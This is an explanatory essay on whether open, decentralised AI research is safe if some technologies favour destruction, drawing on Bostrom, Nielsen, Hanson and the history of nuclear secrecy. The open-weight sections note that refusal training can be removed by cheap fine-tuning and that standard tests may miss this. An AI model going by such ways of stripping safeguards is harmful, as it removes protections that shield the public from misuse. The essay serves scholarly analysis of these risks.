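# Whether open, decentralised AI research can be safe if some technologies favour destruction

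## What open AI research is, and what makes a technology destruction-dominant

Open research is the prompt public release of methods, results and code, so that anyone can build on them. Much of artificial intelligence (AI) research developed this way. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on public servers, and that the companies gave away software that outsiders could use to build their own systems. The economic case for openness is that one person's use of an algorithm doesn't reduce what is available to others, so free release spreads the benefit at very little cost.

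The arrangement works well as long as most discoveries help people and the harmful ones do limited harm. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), writes that for most of his life he thought science was good on balance, and that societies should pursue it aggressively and restrict only the plainly harmful applications. Governments may ban leaded petrol or asbestos, for example, but not the basic research behind them. He now doubts that this principle can hold forever. A few technologies not yet discovered might let one person do enormous damage that nobody could prevent or repair, and advanced AI might make them much easier to find and use. If so, giving everyone the means would include giving them to the rare person who wants to do such damage, and everyone else's good intentions would offer no protection. How serious this risk is depends on what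 developers release and what kind of technology people can reach with it.

### The forms of openness

Bostrom describes openness as having several dimensions, each of which can vary in degree. A developer can publish its scientific ideas, source code, data or safety techniques. It can also be open about what its systems can do and how fast it expects them to improve, or about its goals, plans and governance. At the extreme, a laboratory could in principle install always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings. Even the most open of the large AI efforts in 2017 stopped well short of that.

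These kinds of openness need separating because their effects differ. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, provided it does not reveal too much of anything else. He generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, because a developer that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. He thinks openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare but may also make competitors race harder. He expects openness about scientific ideas and code to bring benefits in the near term, but worries that in the long term it could leave several developers with the same methods so close together that none could pause for safety work without falling behind.

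So a person can consistently want laboratories to publish their safety research and plans but keep their code private. Being "for" or "against" open AI is too coarse a position to argue about. Bostrom's list also omits the trained model, which now causes most of the dispute.

### Model weights and irreversible release

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. A comparatively short program converts an input, such as a question, into numbers and combines these with the weights in a fixed order to produce an output. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Whatever the model has learned is therefore in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

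An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish this from traditional open source, where code, data and methods are all public. Many releases that developers call open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, though they can still use it and retrain it for their own purposes. Such a release is rather poor as open science, but it transfers more or less all of the model's capability, which is what matters for misuse.

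A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets customers send in questions can refuse requests, close accounts, and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once the weights are public, the company can't control the copies this way. Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, and people can duplicate the files, pass them on and run them on machines the developer doesn't know about.

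Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can weaken it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. This takes little money or effort. It can also happen by accident. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning people weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes, and standard tests often failed to detect the loss. Licences do not reliably prevent misuse either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also judges misuse harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

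An irreversible release is not harmful in itself. In July 2025 Hugging Face, the main repository for open-weight models, hosted more than 200,000 that generate text, and among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times as large as others. Nobody needs to be able to recall a small model that drafts emails. Özcan and colleagues also conceded at that time that no widespread catastrophic misuse had occurred, though they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. They are concerned about advanced models, because a developer might learn only after release that such a model helps with something terrible. Experience with closed models gives some warning, but not much if, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated in its November update, open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

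### Open research and decentralised development

Development is decentralised when many independent groups carry it out and none of them can stop the others. Decentralisation and openness often occur together, but they are distinct. Five companies that keep their code secret from one another are decentralised but closed. A single international laboratory would be open but centralised if it published all its code and owned the only computers large enough to run it.

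Bostrom explains how openness tends to produce decentralisation. If everybody has the same algorithms, or even the same code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them can stay near the front. Openness also gives small groups, even the "guy in a garage", a better chance of finishing first. Where all development is secret, each group has to make every discovery itself, and a group twice the size of another has more than twice the chance of winning. Where all development is open and the winner is whoever adds one last insight to a common stock of ideas, a group's chance is roughly proportional to its size.

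This second effect depends on ideas being the main constraint on building advanced AI. If computing power is the constraint instead, open ideas favour whoever can pay for the machines, usually governments and large companies. How widely openness spreads the ability to build advanced AI therefore depends partly on hardware. A laboratory that stops publishing slows the spread of its ideas, but it cannot prevent a rival from working them out independently.

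### Three conditions for destruction-dominance

A destruction-dominant technology is one with which causing great harm is much easier and cheaper than preventing or repairing it. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. The technology can do great harm.
2. A few people with modest resources can use it to do that harm.
3. There is no defence or repair that societies can afford.

This definition compares the resources needed for an attack with those needed to stop it or repair the damage. A technology does not meet it merely because destroying is easier than building. Burning down a house has always been easier than building one, but Nielsen points out that fire becomes much easier to deal with in a society that has fire-retardant materials, firefighters and suitable laws.

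Bostrom and Nielsen describe much the same thing. Bostrom imagines that advances in biotechnology make it cheap to engineer a microorganism that wrecks the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. With many independent actors, he expects somebody to release it eventually, through accident, blackmail, war or a wish for the end of the world. He generalises the example to the possibility that, at some level of technology, nature "too strongly favours destruction over creation". Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for recipes that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern. This last requirement differs slightly from the third condition above because it covers control over people as well as protection against what they do. A state that cannot shield its cities from a weapon may still be able to keep the ingredients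 locked up. In that case the weapon fails the second condition, because ordinary people cannot get what they need to make it.

There is no sharp threshold for how much harm counts as great or how few people count as few. The first two conditions also trade off against each other, so a more destructive technology can be harder to use and still qualify. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that technological progress may at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. He compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If they make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and civilisation might cope. If they make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, one success is enough, and he expects that civilisation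 would probably not last more than a few years.

The third condition can change over time. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open with a discovery and close when protection becomes "reasonably affordable". Nielsen adds that the laws of physics alone do not settle the matter. For example, whether a molecule starts a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it.

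Nielsen illustrates the point with an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release oxygen, so a spark and a little added oxygen might start a fire that spread across the planet. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry is right, the inhabitants are safe as long as they do not understand magnesium, and a good open chemistry journal would be the most dangerous thing they had.

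AI does not fit neatly into this classification. The same pattern-recognition methods can detect intruders in a computer network or help design attacks that escape detection. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore treats offence and defence as results of how people develop, deploy and control a system, rather than as intrinsic properties of it. The worry about open AI applies even if AI itself is not destruction-dominant, because AI could help people make something that is. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes human control.

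### How this differs from offence-dominance between states

Scholars of international relations have long studied a related problem, the balance between offence and defence. They say offence has the advantage when a state can more easily destroy another's army and take its territory than defend its own. One measure of the balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. A balance that favours attackers makes war more likely, because each side has reason to strike first.

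States, however, can turn to deterrence where defence fails. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but a country that can strike back afterwards may deter one. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to strike back, with submarines that an enemy was very unlikely to find. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe this created the conditions for stability. He also reports that some scholars think the world needed a good deal of luck to survive the Cold War, so deterrence doesn't guarantee safety.

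Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something he would hate to lose. Governments usually meet both conditions, but a person who releases a disease anonymously, or who is content to die of it, does not. Bostrom remarks that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do it, a handful of such actors would be no great cause for alarm. The risk is much greater with many actors. If each actor independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of any attack that year is about 1 in 100,000 with ten actors. With ten million actors, the expected number of attacks is ten, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. One in a million is only an illustration, but the risk rises with the number of actors for any small probability.

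Three simple cases show how the conditions work together. The pathogen is hypothetical, and has its properties by stipulation.

| Technology | Great harm? | Few people and modest resources? | No affordable defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | No, a shooting kills a limited number of people | Yes | No, police, barriers and medicine limit the damage | Not destruction-dominant |
| Nuclear missile | Yes | No, it takes the resources of a state | Yes, against a large attack | Offence-dominant between states, where retaliation can deter |
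| Cheap, unstoppable pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Destruction-dominant |

Rifles do great harm in total because they are so common, but even societies that suffer badly from them continue to function. Bostrom allows that many moderate attacks can add up to a catastrophe, but his example of a moderate attack is the destruction of a city.

The nuclear missile falls outside the last category only because it is so hard to make. That difficulty has little to do with energy. Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000, whereas the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The main obstacle is producing the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that bombs would be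 so hard to make when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

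## The case for restricting access to advanced AI

Like Szilard in 1933, people today can't tell how cheap the most destructive undiscovered technologies will turn out to be. The case for restricting access to advanced AI starts from this uncertainty. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will speed up scientific and technological discovery.
2. Some of the technologies that people discover with it may be destruction-dominant.
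3. Open access to advanced AI multiplies the number of people who can reach those technologies.
4. A few of these people would use them.
5. One use is enough for a catastrophe.

If all five premises are true, open access could end in catastrophe, and keeping the number of users small would lower the risk. Since premise 2 is only that such technologies may exist, the conclusion is only that there is a risk of catastrophe.

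That argument justifies restricting access only if the restriction would last long enough to be useful and its drawbacks would be smaller than the harm it prevents. If people need the AI's help at every step of the dangerous work, keeping it away from most of them may be enough. But if the AI's contribution is a recipe short enough for a blog post, restricting the AI does nothing once an authorised user has published the recipe, so the restriction would have to cover discoveries as well as models.

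### From many actors to a vulnerable world

Bostrom made an early version of the argument in his 2017 paper on openness. He imagines a microorganism that is cheap to make but too expensive for anyone to defend against. Its release seems more likely as more independent actors gain access to the biotechnology. He suggests that cyberwarfare, molecular nanotechnology, advanced drones or something that superintelligent AIs develop might also favour destruction.

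The actors in this example have access to biotechnology but need not have any AI. Bostrom connects the example to AI by arguing that if an attack takes far fewer resources than defence, the world may need an arrangement that binds everybody. He thinks this may be easier to reach when only a few actors have advanced AI at the start, and openness increases their number. Openness also makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, which he counts in its favour, but on balance he thinks the political effects of a closer race are bad for humanity's long-term survival.

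His overall verdict on openness is mixed and tentative. He thought that openness might do little harm even in the long term if advanced AI was still far off, because the information would have spread by then anyway. A project could therefore start open and close later. But a developer that keeps this option can't credibly promise to share the most advanced AI, and that promise is one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

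In 2019 Bostrom put the danger more generally by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

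A black ball makes devastation extremely likely as long as civilisation remains in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. First, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is too limited to reliably solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have diverse motives: many want money, power or comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

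Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than twice the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. He sets the threshold far below extinction because he is asking what would justify drastic changes in policing and government, and many people would accept such changes to prevent much less than extinction.

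Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is the part of the hypothesis that bears most directly on open AI. It is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His argument is close to an application of the law of large numbers. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, from ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, mental illness or curiosity about what would happen. If enough people have the means, some of them will almost certainly have the motive too. Hundreds of attacks on cities could add up to devastation even if the attackers didn't cooperate or know of each other.

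Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a part of this residual that no punishment would deter. That is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He offers no survey or crime statistics to support the figure, so it is best read as a judgement about how varied people are.

Restricting access does less to address his other types of vulnerability. In one, a few powerful states have strong incentives to strike first, and limiting the technology to those states would not remove those incentives. In another, many ordinary people each do a little damage because they benefit from it. In a third, a technology has a hidden flaw that causes disaster by accident. More time for checking might help, but a small group of careful scientists could still miss the flaw.

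### How the number of people affects the risk

The earlier arithmetic for ten and ten million actors counted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. A slightly fuller model also allows for failure. It is an illustration, and its inputs are not estimates. Suppose that *N* people have access to a destruction-dominant technology, that each has a chance *q* of trying to use it in a given year, and that each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding. One person then causes a catastrophe that year with probability *qs* and doesn't with probability 1 − *qs*. If people act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − *qs*)^*N*, so the yearly risk is

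1 − (1 − *qs*)^*N*,

which is very close to 1 − exp(−*Nqs*) when *qs* is small. Over ten years the risk is about 1 − exp(−10*Nqs*). The table sets *q* at one in a million throughout.

| People with access (*N*) | Chance that an attempt succeeds (*s*) | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | about 10% | about 63% |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 0.001% | about 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% | about 1% |

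If a million people have access to a technology that could cause a catastrophe, one of them tries to cause one in a typical year, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, a catastrophe within ten years is more likely than not. Cutting the number with access to a hundred makes the risk very small. But making each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed, without restricting access, also lowers the ten-year risk, to about 1 per cent. Better defences could do this, and so could keeping attackers from getting a material they need. The arithmetic is therefore no reason to prefer restricting AI over these measures. The choice depends on which are feasible and what each would cost.

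The model makes the doubtful assumptions that people decide independently and that *q* and *s* stay constant. Bostrom expects that after one attack the idea would occur to many more people, which would raise *q*. An attack might also frighten governments into much stricter policing, lowering both *q* and *s*. Attackers and defenders would also both learn from failures. Differences in *q* among people with access don't change the result much, because only the average matters when the probabilities are small. But a hundred vetted employees may well have a different average from a hundred people picked at random.

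No one knows *q* either. Bostrom's one in a million doesn't supply it, because that figure is the share of people who belong to the apocalyptic residual, while *q* is a chance that recurs every year. If one person in a million would ever try, and would try only once, the 10 per cent in the first row would be the total risk, not the annual risk.

Small restrictions may also achieve less than the table suggests. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker or thousands. If the number needed could fall anywhere within a range of three to six powers of ten, with each power about equally likely, halving the number of attackers makes a difference only in the few cases where the number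 needed lies between the old total and the new one.

The same reasoning applies to access, because *N* and *q* enter the model only as a product. Halving the number of people who can use a dangerous AI system would probably not help much. Cutting it from a million to a hundred might, because that reduces it by a factor of 10,000. The argument therefore supports limiting the most dangerous capabilities to very few people, but gives little support to measures that only make access somewhat less convenient.

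Bostrom does see a use for limiting access to a small group at first. A new technology may be hard to use for its first few years and need specialised equipment, so that only people in a certain kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening those people carefully could then reduce the risk while others work on countermeasures. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Similarly, an AI company can answer customers' questions with its model while keeping the weights private.

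### Well-meaning developers can make the same mistake

The model includes only people who intend harm, but the danger also grows with the number of people who mean well, because they can misjudge what they are doing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) analyses situations in which any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everybody.

Suppose several developers have similar AI models, and each must decide whether to release its model's weights. All of them want what is best for the world. Each estimates the value of a release, with a random error equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, and releases the weights if the estimate is positive. If a release would in fact do harm, most developers may correctly hold back, but the one with the highest estimate may go ahead. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so that developer has in effect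 decided for all the others.

If *p* is the chance that one developer mistakes a harmful release for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* developers does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). A single developer gets it wrong about 16 per cent of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it would be 97 per cent. No developer in this example is selfish or biased, and the average of their estimates would be a good guide, but the highest estimate determines whether the release goes ahead.

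One historical example in this argument is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced them, but virtually none had. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and a touch of home, expecting little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence first, or defer to a law or a group decision. They could also require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, where the true values of possible actions vary as widely as people's errors in estimating them, a person who knows that three others face the same choice should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. With one other person, the threshold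 is about half a standard deviation.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, so the group blocks too many good actions. A licensing system in which several agencies could each veto a release would have this fault. The model therefore supports joint decisions about releases, but not secrecy as such.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a rule against acting alone, and notes that the journal article proposing the rule, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), concedes this. The objection is serious against a general rule but weaker for technologies that favour destruction, because a record of tolerable mistakes tells us little about a mistake that nobody could repair. But someone has to recognise in advance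 which releases belong in that category, and this is what the developers disagree about.

### Why obedient AI would not remove the danger

Much AI safety research aims to build systems that do what their developers intend. Success would largely remove the fear that an AI might pursue its own goals, but Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that much of the danger would remain. He is concerned with artificial superintelligence, which he defines as a system that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent person. An entirely obedient system of this kind could still do enormous damage if a doomsday cult gave it orders.

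A system could obey its developer and refuse to help the cult as long as the developer controls it. But if the cult has the weights, it can train the refusals away, as people already do with open-weight models. Nielsen's argument is therefore strongest against open release. It is weaker against access through a company's own servers, although the company may fail to recognise a dangerous request or have bad intentions itself.

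Much of the urgency comes from the first premise, that AI will speed up discovery. Nielsen says that if superintelligence weren't on the horizon, he would probably leave the dangers of science to future generations, since people have so far dealt with them surprisingly well. He takes seriously the objection that intelligence isn't what holds science back. Much of science depends on observations, some of which take a long time, so many superhuman scientists might help less than expected. He replies that robots could gather data faster and on a much larger scale than people can, and he expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, though new ones would appear. If the objection is right, dangerous discoveries would arrive more slowly and societies would have longer to prepare for each one.

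In *Handling destructive technology*, the researcher Paul Christiano (2016) argues that learning to control AI would only postpone the day when the whole world has to coordinate. People could still use an AI they control to develop destructive technologies, and sooner or later they would have to agree on how to handle these. He nonetheless thinks work on control is likely to be very valuable.

Coordination may not work at all unless the control problem is solved, because institutions strong enough to restrain people might not restrain AI systems more capable than any person. The delay from restricting access can also be useful. Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology will eventually appear, the order matters, and a protective technology should ideally come before the weapon it protects against. This is the idea behind differential technological development. But he adds that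 it offers no lasting solution if destruction still has the advantage once technology is fully mature. Restricting access to AI has the same limitation. It can provide time to develop a defence or reach an agreement, but if neither is possible, it only postpones the catastrophe.

### Whether the world is vulnerable at all

All of this depends on premise 2, and nobody has shown that a destruction-dominant technology is possible. The economist Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) was an early reply to Bostrom's paper. Hanson was sceptical of the claim, common in the technology world, that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes and computer hacking. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

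He cites two people who doubted it too. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

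This is good evidence against the claim that individuals had been growing steadily more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which doesn't require a trend. A single discovery could be enough, and a chart of earlier weapons would not have predicted it. Still, the record suggests that very destructive technologies have tended to need large organisations, and anyone who thinks AI will change this has to explain how.

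Hanson also worries that policy built on unlikely extreme scenarios may go wrong, just as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. For every such scenario that calls for more government, there may be another that calls for less, and weighing them against each other is very hard. Bostrom concedes that a world government could fall permanently under the control of a harmful ideology, and he says his paper doesn't settle whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be good on balance.

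Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. This is roughly the claim that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance remain as limited as they are. He thinks most technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it, and he has come to doubt it himself. He doesn't mean it as a strict negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, and both could be true. For example, a technology that would almost certainly kill a fifth of humanity but leave civilisation standing would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's definition, though it could still be friendly by Nielsen's.

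One argument for a friendly world is that if there were a very easy way to wreck the planet, it would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen accepts this for some cases but thinks it fails in general. Even ordinary molecules can be arranged in so many ways that chance has tried only a tiny fraction of them in billions of years. Someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous arrangements. If so, the planet's survival so far is weak evidence of what a directed search might find, and AI would make such searches faster.

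Nielsen believes that people will probably discover recipes for ruin if science continues under present institutions, but he calls this an opinion and doesn't argue for it in full. He also gives three reasons why it is hard to prove. Any route to disaster that people can already describe in detail doesn't require a superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And those who know of a plausible route have good reason not to publish it. These reasons are sensible, but a sceptic could fairly answer that they would equally excuse a lack of evidence for an imaginary danger.

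In the 2019 paper, Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but says it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be "at all confident" that it is false. Neither Hanson's missing data series nor the planet's survival justifies that confidence. But a hypothesis we can't rule out may still be unlikely, and Bostrom himself says that the reason for stronger protection is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the technology in the first row of the table is possible at all, the ten-year risk in the model falls from 63 per cent to about 6 per cent. That is still a very large risk of catastrophe, but it depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the risk would be less than 0.01 per cent.

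## The case for open science in the atomic age

In January 1939, nuclear physicists had to act on an unmeasured probability of this kind when they learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, had split uranium atoms with neutrons. Szilard, by then a refugee in New York, thought the discovery might lead to a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, called this a remote possibility. Szilard recalls in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration* (1969), that their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by "remote". Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if people may die of it.

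Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing it down, since it would probably not work, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would work and taking precautions, starting with an end to publishing.

### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. The reaction grows exponentially if these neutrons cause more than one further split on average, and dies out if they cause fewer than one. If they cause two, about 80 steps are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. Nobody had yet measured the number of neutrons, and Szilard wanted to keep the result out of the journals.

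Szilard had tried something similar before. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart (1976) describes how Szilard patented his idea for a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy entirely alien. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

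On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the main French group. He warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on any restrictions. No cable came in the following weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard but did not mention secrecy. In mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

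Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he had agreed to accept a majority decision against it, and the *Physical Review* was holding their papers. After the French article appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the exact number of neutrons was still unpublished. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans could read French results while the French could not read American ones.

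On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a specific plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and also doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results.

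Joliot refused, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They thought a bomb was many years off, because nobody had seriously considered making one from anything but tons of natural uranium. In a letter to Szilard of 19 April 1939, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

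Three days later *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union too. Publication therefore had a real downside, though German physicists could soon have made the measurement themselves.

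### The secrets that physicists kept

Szilard persisted. In July he told Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that secrecy about those might serve as "a sort of second line of defense". This secrecy was much more effective than the first attempt.

After war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The American government's uranium committee let the physicists decide whether to publish. In February 1940 Szilard completed a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the *Physical Review* to delay it. He also used the paper as leverage. Einstein told the government that it would appear in due course if officials weren't interested in the work.

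A more important secret concerned carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but their senior colleague George Pegram eventually persuaded him to keep it quiet. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption and wrongly concluded that it was too high. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is hard to know, because Germany gave its project far fewer resources than America did, but the secrecy did leave German scientists with a harder way to build a reactor.

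In May, Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to withhold a paper that in effect described how to make plutonium in a reactor. In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step of the same process. They had not seen its connection with fission, so they had no reason to withhold it. Protests from physicists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he had set up. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks he had stopped open publication of all sensitive American fission research, without government participation. Glenn Seaborg and others at the University of California discovered plutonium that winter, and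 a book review in Inference (2021) notes that the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

So scientists can censor themselves, even though many of them hate doing it. But they succeeded only when Germany was overrunning France, and only in a small field with few important journals. Their silence also led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to infer in 1942 that the United States was working on a bomb. He had noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it.

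### Bohr's open world

By the time Bohr escaped from Denmark in the autumn of 1943, governments had taken over the keeping of nuclear secrets. He accepted secrecy as a wartime measure but thought that it would become dangerous in itself if it continued into peacetime. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes at length from memoranda that he wrote in 1944, 1945 and 1948. His argument runs roughly as follows:

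1. The American and British lead would not last. Bohr expected production to become easier, so that any nation with "great industrial resources" might soon be able to build such weapons.
2. Governments that cannot see what their rivals are doing have to allow for the worst. Fear of falling behind leads each of them to work on weapons in secret, and this secrecy gives the others the same fear.
3. Only a universal agreement that governments really trust can prevent this race.
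4. To trust it, they must be able to check that nobody is cheating. They would have to share scientific information and open every major industrial and military project to international control.
5. No government would give up so much secrecy without a guarantee of common security in return.
6. The side with the lead should make the offer early. If it waited until others were well advanced with their own preparations, the offer might look like coercion.

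The fourth step depends on the unusual effort needed to produce a bomb's explosive material, which is why Bohr thought inspection could work. A standing committee of experts would follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls in response. Open science would help inspectors by showing them what methods existed and which signs to look for.

Bohr wanted openness so that states could restrict the bomb without having to take each other's word for it. In his 1945 memorandum, he asked for international control over the manufacture and use of the dangerous materials, with industrial nuclear power allowed only under safeguards to prevent anyone from assembling the material into an explosive. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote in a 1964 essay on Bohr and atomic weapons that Bohr allowed for privacy but thought that anything threatening the world's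 security had to be open to the world.

Roosevelt spoke with Bohr at length in August 1944. Churchill dismissed the atomic bomb as "just a bigger bomb", according to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*. On 18 September the two leaders rejected the idea of informing the world about the bomb with a view to international control. Their record of the meeting, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (named after the project's code name), also calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so telling Stalin that it existed would have given away little.

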